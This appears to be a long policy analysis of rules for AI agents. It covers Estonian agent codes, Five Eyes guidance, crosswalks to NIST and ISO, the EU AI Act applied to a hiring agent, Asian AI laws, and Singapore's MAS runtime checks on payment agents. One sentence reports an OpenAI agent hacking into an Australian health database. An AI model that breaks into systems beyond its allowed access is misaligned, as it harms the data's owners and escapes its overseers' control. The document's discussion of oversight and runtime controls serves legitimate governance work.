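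On 12 November, Estonia's cabinet approved a bill that would amend the Public Information Act and let people register a code for an agent (Teige, 2026, *Estonia's Code for AI*). Parliament must still approve the bill before it takes effect. Meanwhile, the Estonian Information System Authority is preparing the rules and technology that public services will need. Its *Reason Reserve / Aruait* lists the aims as checking an agent's authority, defining who is responsible and making the agent's actions traceable.

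Singapore's approach to identifying agents is less settled than Estonia's. IMDA advises each company to identify its own agents, but a company's internal list is of little use to an outsider who receives a request from one of them. Estonia's code would help in that situation. In November's parliamentary debate on a registry, Singapore official Jasmin Lau named Estonia, China and the United States as countries exploring trusted identities for agents, AsiaOne reported.

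An identity code can show that an agent belongs to the shop owner and may spend €200, but not whether the agent will spend the money sensibly. Estonia would still need the kind of testing and supervision IMDA describes.

### New Zealand: advice written with larger allies

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May 2026 with agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The non-binding guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate AI agents.

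The five countries are more cautious than Singapore. They want organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, avoid giving them broad access to critical systems, and introduce them gradually, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. IMDA also recommends narrow access and a gradual start, but it gives companies more help deciding how to run a riskier agent.

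The Australian edition of *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) also suggests asking whether a repetitive task needs to exist before automating it. Removing an unnecessary task, such as filling in a form that nobody reads, is safer than building an agent to do it.

As of June 2026, New Zealand's digital office listed no public-service guidance specific to agents. The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* covers AI in general and generative AI. The office's voluntary toolkit so far contains an AI policy template and advice on keeping records, according to *About the AI Toolkit*. *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027* includes plans for an assurance model and safety certification but doesn't mention agents.

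New Zealand and its allies co-author advice that reaches five countries. It is hard to say how much of that advice is New Zealand's, and American companies would presumably have received much the same guidance without New Zealand's involvement.

### How much choice does a small government have?

The five governments differ most in whom they address and in how close their documents are to binding law.

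| Government | Document and body | Date (2026) | Addressed to | What it asks | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Agentic Framework, IMDA | January, revised in May | Organisations that deploy agents | Limit risks, keep people accountable, add technical controls, prepare users | Voluntary |
| Hong Kong | Guidance on agentic AI, privacy commissioner | August | Organisations and individuals that handle personal data | Protect personal data that agents use | Advisory, under a binding privacy law |
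| UAE | Manual for designing services, National Committee for Agentic AI | August | Federal ministries and agencies | Get consent, complete the request, hand over to staff when needed | Supports a Cabinet mandate on ministries |
| Estonia | Bill on agent codes, cabinet | November | People who use agents | Register a code that links an agent to a person | Bill |
| New Zealand | Joint security guidance, cyber agencies of five countries | May | Organisations that build or run agents | Start with low-risk tasks and restrict access | Advisory |

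Singapore, Hong Kong, the UAE and New Zealand can choose soft law, publishing advice now and legislating later or never. The UAE has already taken different routes for different subjects. In May, at the same meeting where it divided up the work on agents, its Cabinet approved drafting a law on AI in healthcare that will cover licensing and liability.

Larger powers can still influence governments that are legally free to make their own choices. Hong Kong drew on a mainland Chinese text, and New Zealand wrote with its intelligence allies. Singapore therefore has to compete for the attention of other small governments with larger powers, which often have closer ties to those governments.

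Estonia and Malta have less choice because, as EU members, they are subject to the EU AI Act and cannot relax it through national guidance. They can still act where EU law leaves room, as Estonia is doing with agent codes, or help organisations apply the law. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2026) found that public bodies struggled with legal restrictions on AI, mainly data protection rules, and called for more guidance, training and advice.

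EU membership gives Estonia and Malta a vote on rules for the whole EU market, while Singapore can only try to persuade the officials who write them.

Many other small states mainly use rules and products made elsewhere. A ministry with two or three AI specialists may buy an agent from an American company and accept its default settings. Singapore's framework could save that ministry the work of drafting its own, but following it requires staff who can model threats, examine logs and test the system. Training and shared tools may therefore help more than another document. AsiaOne reported that Singapore intends to offer some of this, including common testing tools for agents, when it chairs ASEAN in 2027.

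### Malta and the value of being first

Malta tried to become an early leader in AI certification by launching a voluntary national programme in 2019, which its government presented as the first in the world. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, a regulator created in 2018, ran the programme. It based the programme on a similar scheme for blockchain technology, in which independent auditors examined a system before the authority certified it.

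Malta had a head start of about five years on the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024. But a Maltese certificate doesn't give companies a presumption of compliance with the Act. For that, they have to follow harmonised European standards, so the certificate could not become the European benchmark on its own, however many firms applied for it.

Singapore's label for connected devices came after Finland's but spread because foreign agencies accepted it and ISO used its text. A small country seems to gain more from partners who rely on its work than from publishing first. Malta is an imperfect comparison, because the European Union, to which it belongs, made the later rules. Still, Hong Kong was free to build on Singapore's seven-month-old framework but named a newer Chinese text instead.

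### The AI Playbook for Small States

Singapore has also tried to reach small governments as a group. IMDA and Rwanda's Ministry of Information Communication Technology and Innovation wrote the *AI Playbook for Small States* and announced it in May 2024. They consulted members of the Digital Forum of Small States, according to AI Verify Foundation. The Digital Forum is the digital arm of the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations with more than 100 members, which Singapore founded in 1992.

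The Playbook deals with problems that small states share: too little money, too few specialists, poor access to data, and the need for people to trust AI. On trust, it points to governance frameworks and practical testing tools such as Singapore's AI Verify. A government that follows the advice may therefore end up using Singapore's toolkit, which could suit both sides because the software is free and a small ministry is unlikely to build its own.

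A government can join the Forum of Small States, or comment on a draft, without changing anything at home. More than half of the UN's member states belong to the forum, well above the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm might start to spread rapidly, but membership doesn't show that a state has adopted a norm. Better evidence of adoption would be a national policy that cites the Playbook or an agency that started using AI Verify because of it, and AI Verify Foundation gives no example of either.

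The Playbook also appeared well before Singapore's work on agents, but it describes itself as a living document, so a chapter on agents could be added. For a ministry with two or three specialists, the most useful version might be a short list of questions to ask a vendor: what the agent can access, which actions it can't undo, and how to switch it off.

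## How do voluntary frameworks fit with binding law abroad?

A Singapore company that follows the Agentic Framework may have customers in Germany, Texas or Vietnam, where AI laws carry penalties. Its work under the framework should help it comply, since regulators there also want to know what an AI system can do and who supervises it. But the framework has no legal force in those places, so the company still has to meet the requirements of each local law.

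### How crosswalks work

Singapore published its first crosswalk with the United States in October 2023. It matches AI Verify to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. NIST's framework divides risk management into four functions, each with numbered categories. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "Map" covers an AI system's context and possible effects, "Measure" covers testing and tracking, and "Manage" covers acting on the results.

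IMDA and NIST compared their frameworks item by item, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*. They listed NIST's categories in one column and, in the other, the AI Verify checks that would help a company achieve each category. The same check can appear beside more than one category. For example, accountability check 9.1.1 appears beside both Govern 4 and Govern 5.

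The mapping between AI Verify and NIST's framework leaves out AI Verify's software tests because that framework has no testing software to match them to. A company can still use the test results as evidence. For example, if NIST suggests measuring how error rates differ between groups, AI Verify's fairness test can supply the numbers.

Some of the matches are loose. Govern 4 covers whether teams have a culture of considering and communicating risk, and NIST (2023) matches it to every fairness check in AI Verify and some other checks. A bank could pass all of those checks and still have staff who are afraid to report a problem. The crosswalk doesn't rate how close each match is, so a reader has to compare the original texts.

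A second crosswalk, IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), covers NIST's profile for generative AI and is more detailed, matching individual actions instead of broad categories. But it matches four NIST actions on environmental impact to the same AI Verify check, so a company that has passed that check can't assume it has taken all four.

The third crosswalk is to the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. AI Verify Foundation presents it as a way to show alignment with the standard "without onerous cost". But the foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) maps only the controls in the standard's Annex A, such as those on data quality and suppliers. To be certified, a company also has to meet the main clauses, which require internal audits and regular reviews by management. AI Verify may give an auditor useful evidence, but completing it doesn't make a company ready for certification.

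Crosswalks also go out of date. AI Verify's safety checks ended at 4.6 in the 2023 version and ran to at least 4.10 by 2025. A company using the older crosswalk with the newer checklist could miss checks or look up the wrong ones.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, which also lists Japanese and South Korean crosswalks, cautions that listing a crosswalk doesn't mean NIST endorses it or that either of the documents it compares fully covers the other. A crosswalk is therefore most useful as an index that helps a company reuse evidence and spot gaps, but following one framework doesn't amount to following the other.

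No such index seems to exist for the Agentic Framework. In June 2026, NIST listed two crosswalks to AI Verify and none to the Agentic Framework. AI Verify Foundation's library doesn't offer one with the framework, and version 1.5 of the framework doesn't contain one. The AI Verify crosswalks are a poor substitute because IMDA wrote AI Verify before it had any advice on agents' permissions and identities.

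### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act has no legal category called "agent". The Act regulates AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition easily covers agents, such as one that sends emails or changes a database.

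What the law then requires depends on the agent's use. Nannini and colleagues classify agents by the field they work in, what they do and whose rights they affect. Two agents with identical software can therefore have very different duties attached:

| Agent | Main consequence under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Answers customers and pays refunds | Transparency duties, with high-risk duties if it feeds into certain credit or insurance decisions |
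| Screens and ranks job applicants | High-risk duties |
| Writes and deploys code | Transparency duties |
| Processes invoices and triggers payments | High-risk duties only if it assesses people's creditworthiness |

The Act also distinguishes the underlying model from the system built on it. If a Singapore company builds a hiring agent on an American model, it has different duties from the model's developer. The Singapore company is the "provider" of the hiring agent, and an employer that uses it is the "deployer". The Act applies to the provider even if it is based outside the EU, as long as it sells the agent there or an employer uses the agent's results there.

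### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. National Law Review reports that the new date is 2 December 2027 for hiring, education, credit assessment and several other uses. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the rules for AI in products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

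| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to promote AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August, and new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material |
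| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for hiring and the other uses in Annex III of the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that already have EU safety rules |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* treats the last date as the end of the main roll-out. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says the new bans start on 2 December 2026. The law firm Cobalt stresses that the amendments did not postpone the general transparency duties, so the refund agent's owner must already make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

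According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, the Commission's November 2025 proposal would have started high-risk duties once the Commission confirmed that companies had enough support, including standards and guidelines, or in December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. The final law has fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, but companies will have to comply in December 2027 even if the standards are late.

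### Why harmonised standards matter so much

A company can meet the Act's requirements in any way that works, but it must be able to prove that it has. If it follows a harmonised standard, regulators must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

No foreign framework, however good, gives a presumption of compliance with EU law. The Commission asks Europe's standards bodies to write a harmonised standard for a particular law, then assesses the text before citing it in the Official Journal. IMDA's guidance hasn't gone through that process. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give the presumption either, so a company that uses a crosswalk to move from AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001 gets no closer to it. The only close substitute is a "common specification", which the Commission can write itself when suitable standards are missing.

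The European standards were still unfinished in early 2026. Nannini and colleagues list seven main drafts, on quality management, risk management, oversight and logging, accuracy, cybersecurity, data and bias. Only the quality management draft had completed its public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026 and had agreed to skip a later vote for six of the most delayed drafts.

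It is also uncertain how well these standards will suit agents. Nannini and colleagues expect them to deal with autonomy and tool use, since the law's requirements can't be met otherwise. But they also cite The Future Society, a think tank, which concluded in a report that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

Singapore has a long route into this system through ISO. The European programme includes supporting standards that began there, including one on logging. Singapore's proposed international standard on AI testing could join them if ISO adopts it and the European bodies then take it up. Singapore's label for connected devices took five years to get as far as ISO.

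### EU guidance on agents

European officials have published little on how the Act applies to agents. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents, their use of tools or changes in their behaviour after launch. They add that the Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary" in its list of frequently asked questions. Raji and Bashir found that neither the EU nor the United States had a governance framework specific to agentic AI.

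Other EU bodies have covered parts of the subject. The European Data Protection Supervisor has described what agentic AI is, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has recommended security measures for autonomous agents. In mid-2026, the Commission also issued guidelines on the transparency duties and drafted others on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firms Cobalt and Paul Weiss. Both sets of guidelines apply to AI systems in general.

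The lack of EU guidance makes Singapore's framework more useful in Europe. A German company that has to design human oversight for an agent can find practical suggestions in IMDA's text, though a German regulator doesn't have to give them any weight.

### A hiring agent under both documents

X0PA, a company that sells recruitment software, contributed a case study to version 1.5 of the Agentic Framework. X0PA's agents score and rank applicants and help with interviews. Recruiters and hiring managers still decide whom to shortlist and select, and they can override the agents' recommendations. X0PA gradually introduced the agents to its existing customers.

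If X0PA sold the same product to an employer in Germany, the product would be a high-risk system, because Annex III of the Act lists filtering applications and evaluating candidates among its uses. The Act has an exception for systems that only do minor or preparatory work, but X0PA's product probably wouldn't qualify, even though people make the final decisions. The exception never covers systems that profile people, and it is hard to rank applicants without profiling them.

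X0PA would then have to meet Articles 9 to 15 as the provider, while the employer would have to meet Article 26 as the deployer. Much of this resembles what IMDA already recommends:

| Article | What the Act requires | Closest advice or practice in the framework | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | A continuous process covering health, safety and fundamental rights, with tests against measures chosen beforehand | Assess the risk factors, limit the agent, test it and repeat after changes | Partial |
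| 12, records | Automatic logs throughout the system's life | Log each step and protect the record from deletion | Close |
| 13, information for deployers | Instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations | X0PA explains its scores and trains users on known weaknesses | Partial |
| 14, human oversight | People who can understand, override and stop the system, and who know about automation bias | People approve key steps, and the company checks that reviewers are paying attention | Close |
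| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Suitable performance, and protection against errors, attacks and biased feedback | Test with errors and unusual cases, and enforce limits outside the prompt | Partial |
| 26, deployers' duties | Competent overseers, monitoring, logs for at least six months and notice to applicants | Assign responsibilities, train staff and monitor the agent | Partial |

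The framework is most helpful on human oversight. Article 14 requires a design that lets reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but doesn't explain how to tell whether they have stopped paying attention. IMDA suggests tracking override rates and response times, which X0PA could build into its product.

IMDA prefers to set limits in the system rather than in the prompt, which also fits the European approach to security. Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard implementing Article 15 for agents must deal with permissions in the system's architecture, outside the language model. If X0PA's agent can't open payroll records, X0PA has already done some of the work such a standard would require.

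On risk management, IMDA and Article 9 differ mainly in whose risks a company must consider. IMDA lets a company decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. An employer could reasonably tolerate unfairly rejecting a few applicants if it still fills the job, because the harm falls on those applicants. Article 9 doesn't allow X0PA to do the same, because the risk assessment has to cover applicants' fundamental rights.

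X0PA tells recruiters that its agents may misread unusual career paths and are less confident about candidates with little recorded history. Article 13 requires providers to disclose limitations like these, but the instructions must also state the system's level of accuracy, and the case study gives no figures. Workday, a business software company whose recruiter agent appears in another IMDA case study, gives its users factsheets on what each agent can and can't do. These are closer to the format the Act requires, though IMDA reports no accuracy figures for Workday either.

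When recruiters override a recommendation, X0PA can use the correction to refine the system. If some recruiters are biased against older applicants, the agent could learn to rank older people lower, and recruiters would then see fewer of them. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to guard against this kind of feedback loop. IMDA presents this feedback as a form of user control and mentions no such safeguard.

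X0PA would also need to test for bias. A separate article of the Act, on data quality, requires providers to look for biases and deal with them. The 2026 amendments give companies more room to process sensitive personal data for that purpose, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Singapore's language-model testing kit would be more useful to X0PA here than the Agentic Framework, because it includes a test that submits the same CV under different names.

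IMDA's advice largely leaves out job applicants. IMDA advises companies to inform people who interact with an agent, but an applicant may upload a CV without ever exchanging a message with one. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Another article gives applicants a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

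### What the framework can't supply

Three parts of the European system have no counterpart in Singapore's framework.

- **Conformity assessment:** Before selling the agent, X0PA would have to check it against the Act, prepare detailed technical documentation, sign a declaration and add the CE mark. For hiring systems, the provider can do this itself, without an outside body. A report from one of Singapore's accredited testers could support the documentation, but the accreditation has no standing in the EU procedure.
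- **Registration:** X0PA would have to enter itself and the agent in an EU database. IMDA recommends that a company keep a central record of its own agents, but nobody outside the company can consult it.
- **Fines:** A breach of these duties can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although small companies pay no more than the lower amount. Ignoring IMDA's advice carries no penalty.

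X0PA would also have to appoint a representative in the EU, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities.

A provider must reassess a high-risk system after any substantial change that the original assessment didn't plan for. An agent that adapts as it works can make it hard to tell when such a change has happened. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. IMDA's advice to define what triggers a review would help X0PA notice changes, but X0PA would also have to decide before launch how much the agent may learn from recruiters' corrections, and document the limits.

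The Agentic Framework could save X0PA much of the design work on oversight, logging and access, and a smaller part of the risk assessment. X0PA would still have to complete all the formal steps. The employer would probably benefit more, because Article 26 is mostly about organising people, which is also what IMDA's framework does best. IMDA could save both of them more work by publishing a crosswalk between the framework and the Act that marks the gaps as well as the matches.

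### Legal credit in American states

Some American states have written recognised frameworks into their laws. A company that follows one of these frameworks has a defence, known as a safe harbour, if the state accuses it of breaking the law.

The clearest example is the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits several uses of AI, including systems intended to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework.

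A company could argue that the Agentic Framework qualifies, since a national government published it. But the Texas law doesn't specify how much recognition is enough, and it would be hard to show substantial compliance with advice that mostly consists of things to consider. Following the NIST profile directly would be safer. The 2025 crosswalk covers that profile, so a company that already uses AI Verify could reuse some of its evidence.

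Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, was more demanding. It named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and accepted other recognised frameworks only if they were substantially equivalent or stricter. It would probably be hard to show that the Agentic Framework meets that test, because it sets few firm requirements. In 2025, legislators postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite it, so a company should check the current statute before relying on this defence.

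Other state laws offer few uses for a document aimed at deployers. Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). From 2028, the largest of these developers must hire independent auditors with demonstrated competence in the safety of such models. Singapore's accreditation would be weak evidence of that competence, since its testers assess applications built on models rather than the models themselves.

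### Asian neighbours that chose legislation

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the same day that Singapore launched the Agentic Framework in Davos. It imposes extra duties on "high-impact" AI, including systems used in recruitment and loan decisions. Companies must manage risks, arrange human oversight, keep documents and be able to explain results. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly US$20,000, which gives a large employer much less to fear than the EU's fines do. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

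Vietnam adopted an AI law in 2025 and published its list of high-risk systems on 30 June 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons, the list covers education, ethnic and religious affairs, healthcare, banking, the judicial sector and transport. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before they enter service. Most companies have until 1 March 2027 to comply, while some healthcare, education and financial systems that were running before 15 August 2026 have until 1 September 2027.

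Malaysia is still working on a bill that would create a central AI authority and sort AI systems into three levels of risk. Its National AI Office consulted on the proposal in July 2026. Risk would depend on four harms: death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of liberty and breach of a written law. A hiring agent would therefore probably count as high-risk only if it was likely to break another law, such as one on personal data. The bill would cover systems designed, developed or used in Malaysia, wherever their servers are.

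Australia may soon follow. In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a plan for mandatory AI standards, which Simmons & Simmons describe as a clear shift away from voluntary tools. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

### One agent, several sets of rules

These laws classify different agents as high-risk. The European and South Korean lists include recruitment, but Vietnam's doesn't. Vietnam's list includes systems that automatically carry out electronic banking transactions, whereas an agent that only makes payments isn't high-risk in the EU. A company could therefore face its strictest legal obligations for its hiring agent in Germany and for its payment agent in Vietnam.

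| Place | Is a hiring agent high-risk? | Is a bank's payment agent high-risk? | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Not unless it also does something on the high-risk list, such as assessing creditworthiness | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| South Korea | Yes, as "high-impact" | Not for payments alone | In force, with a grace period for fines |
| Vietnam | Not on the list | Yes, if it carries out transactions automatically | Most systems must comply by March 2027 |
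| Malaysia | Probably only if it risks breaking another law | Probably only if it risks breaking another law | Consultation on a bill |

A company that works across the region could use the Agentic Framework as its internal baseline. Limits on access, good logs and trained reviewers are useful under all these laws, and the company can set them up once for all its offices. Singapore has no comparable AI statute, although employers and banks there must follow other binding rules.

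The company would then need to check each agent against each country's list. Nannini and colleagues recommend starting with a complete inventory of what an agent does, what data it handles, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. Following IMDA's advice to catalogue agents and their permissions would produce much of that inventory, but the company would have to add the people affected.

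Some companies will find it cheaper to build every hiring agent to the EU's requirements, as Bradford's account of the Brussels effect predicts. Doing so would also cover most of the practical work in South Korea, but not the paperwork. An EU declaration of conformity doesn't replace Vietnam's assessment, and although Singapore has agreements that let manufacturers use its device label abroad, it has none for agents.

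## When does voluntary guidance become binding at home?

Singapore has no general AI act, so the Agentic Framework has no legal force of its own, at home or abroad. But its advice can still become binding. An older statute may already cover the harm, a regulator may press the firms it licenses to follow the advice, or a buyer may write it into a contract. A judge may also treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful company does.

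### What ministers told parliament

Members of parliament asked about compulsory rules for AI at least four times between February and August 2026. On 25 February, Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would mandate content filters and watermarks for high-risk tools, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok. He also asked how the ministry would audit AI models against its own framework. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing and that it would update its policies as they matured, but it didn't describe any audits.

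On 6 May, Sylvia Lim asked how the ministry would ensure human accountability for agents that deal with the public when no rule requires companies to disclose them, and what would trigger a move from a voluntary code to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. In its written answer, MDDI (2026) told organisations not to allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, which is firmer than most of the framework's own wording. It named no trigger, and said that because uses and safeguards were still evolving, it would keep monitoring them and adjust the framework as necessary.

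Alex Yeo got a fuller reply on 7 July. He had asked which risks would meet the test in an update to the national AI strategy, where the government promised to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". MDDI (2026) gave three considerations: how people deploy the technology, what kind of harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm. It added that where existing measures fall short, the government will act if it can design "a suitable response".

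These considerations are sensible, but nobody could use them to predict when a rule will come. The third is also hard to apply, because the ministry can't judge whether existing measures work without knowing how often agents cause harm, and the Agentic Framework doesn't require companies to report incidents. Yeo had also asked whether the ministry would mandate human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as those about jobs, and the answer contained no commitment.

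On 5 August, Cai asked what standard of care applies to companies whose agents act without human review of each decision, and whether requirements would become mandatory where the consequences are serious. MDDI (2026) repeated the framework's advice on oversight roles and risk controls, then referred him to the July answer.

The questions became more pressing in October, after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian health database. The minister, Josephine Teo, wrote that no Singapore agency had received a report of an unsupervised agent attacking its systems (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review*). Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How told parliament that existing guidelines and regulations cover agents while the government reviews its frameworks. He said sector regulators already work with operators of critical information infrastructure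 on the safeguards they need, "whether voluntary or not". Compulsory rules for agents may therefore appear first in sectors such as energy or banking.

Lim's question from May was still unanswered after the November debate on a registry for agents. According to AsiaOne, Jasmin Lau said that people need to know who an agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it, but she proposed to achieve this by working with industry and building on emerging standards.

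### Laws that already cover some of the harm

MDDI's main argument for waiting is that existing laws already deal with many AI risks. Its July answer cites the Workplace Fairness Act, which had not yet taken effect. Under the Act, employers that use AI tools will have to meet the same requirements for fair and merit-based employment practices as other employers. If a hiring agent like X0PA's ranked older applicants lower because of their age, the employer couldn't use the software as an excuse.

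A law of this kind makes parts of the framework more valuable, even though it doesn't mention the framework. The employer has a legal duty to treat applicants fairly, and one way to meet that duty is to follow IMDA's advice on testing, logs and human review. The employer can use other methods as long as it treats applicants fairly.

MDDI also cites the Online Criminal Harms Act, which lets the police prevent and disrupt scams that use AI. That helps against criminals who use agents, but probably not against an honest company whose agent makes a costly mistake.

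Parliament has also passed a new law where the government thought existing measures inadequate. The Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act targets digitally generated or manipulated content about election candidates. Legislators could describe that harm quite precisely, but a similar ban for agents is harder to write, because an action such as deleting a file or sending a payment can be harmful in one case and may be what the user wanted in another.

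### What the central bank expects of banks

Financial firms face the most detailed expectations. MAS, the central bank, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that they apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, and that MAS will introduce them in stages. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that they cover AI agents.

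| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026 | MAS consults on a draft |
| 20 March 2026 | MAS publishes a handbook and case studies developed with an industry consortium |
| 7 October 2026 | MAS issues the final guidelines |
| During 2027 | MAS consults on what further guidance firms need for agents |
| 7 October 2027 | Expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect |
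| 7 October 2028 | Expectations on controls across an AI system's life cycle, and on firms' capabilities, take effect |

MAS wants boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks, with clear responsibilities. Firms should identify, assess and manage those risks, including risks from outside suppliers, throughout a system's life, and match their effort to the risk, as Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) summarises. The November draft was more concrete and expected each firm to find out where it uses AI, keep an accurate inventory and assess how much each use matters, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

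Many banks will buy their agents from suppliers. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that an institution must answer for the AI in services it delivers, even when another company developed or operates it. IMDA tells deployers much the same but doesn't inspect them, whereas MAS supervises banks continuously and can ask to see the inventory.

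A bank that ignores the guidelines commits no offence and faces no civil penalty. However, Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* explains that MAS considers how well an institution follows its guidelines when it assesses the institution's overall risk. If MAS isn't satisfied, it can require the institution to take extra measures. According to a copy of MAS's own description on AML-CFT, a compliance website, MAS also encourages firms to observe "the spirit" of guidelines, which leaves a bank less room to comply only on paper.

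MAS can also issue notices, which are legally binding. In August 2019 it issued a Notice on Cyber Hygiene, which turned key parts of its Technology Risk Management Guidelines into legal requirements a year later. These included prompt security updates and stronger login checks. MAS had years of experience with the guidelines by then, and it made only the basic measures compulsory.

The AI guidelines could also become binding. MDDI's July answer says that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for later policy. It names the MAS guidelines and the Ministry of Health's updated guidelines on AI in healthcare. The government thus openly regards voluntary guidance in finance as a possible first stage of regulation.

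But the timetable is slow for agents. Controls across the life cycle, which presumably include testing and monitoring, take effect last, two years after MAS issued the guidelines. The consultation on agents will produce further guidance even later. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong defended a principles-based approach, saying it helps firms manage risks proportionately as AI evolves. Principles stay useful longer than technical rules, but a bank that deploys a payment agent in 2026 needs to know now which actions the agent may take alone.

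### Checking an agent before it pays

MAS has offered a more specific answer in Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a white paper of 3 July 2026, where "runtime" means the moment when an agent acts. MAS wrote it with eight companies, which PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists as Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is for agents that take actions themselves, such as starting payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit.

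SAFR governs three things, as Baker McKenzie (2026) describes it: what an agent has authority to do, how the institution assesses each proposed action before carrying it out, and what records it keeps. Suppose a manufacturer's agent asks the bank to pay a supplier $40,000. The checks might run like this:

1. The bank verifies the agent's identity and confirms that it acts for the manufacturer.
2. It compares the payment with the agent's mandate. The manufacturer may have approved this supplier, but only for invoices up to $25,000.
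3. Because the payment exceeds the limit, the bank holds it and asks a person at the manufacturer to decide.
4. The bank records the request, the rule that stopped it and the person's decision.

The bank needs only a clear mandate and a payment system that won't proceed without the check; it doesn't need to know why the agent wanted to pay. IMDA prefers this kind of limit. Simmons & Simmons report that MAS's reason for checking at this point is that agents can act faster than people can practically intervene, and earlier testing can't cover every payment an agent later proposes.

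The records may help as much as the checks. If the payment turns out to be wrong, the manufacturer and the bank can use them to see whether the mandate was too broad, the check failed or a person approved a mistake. They then have evidence to use in arguing about who should pay.

Checking an agent's authority doesn't show whether its action is wise. An agent could move a retired client's savings into a volatile fund that the mandate permits, and every check would pass. A fraudster could also get a large payment through by splitting it into many small ones, unless the bank adds them up. So the protection depends heavily on how well the mandate is written.

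Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, defended tight mandates for AI agents at an HSBC event on 17 November (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). He said a family office doesn't approve every trade an outside manager makes, and he saw no reason to give an AI agent looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager. He also warned that existing financial safeguards may not contain the risks of agents that decide and trade quickly on their own. Minister of State Alvin Tan, speaking separately, wanted guardrails in finance proportionate to the risk.

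Menon's comparison probably understates the difference between agents and portfolio managers. If a portfolio manager ignores a mandate, clients can sue the firm and the manager can lose a career, which an agent doesn't have. A firm may also run a thousand copies of an agent with the same fault. These differences are a reason to give agents narrower mandates than people, at least until firms have good records of how agents perform.

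According to MAS, industry participants have tested SAFR in payments and treasury operations, wealth management, compliance reviews and client engagement. These pilots show that firms can fit the checks into real work, but not how many bad payments the checks stop or how many good ones they delay.

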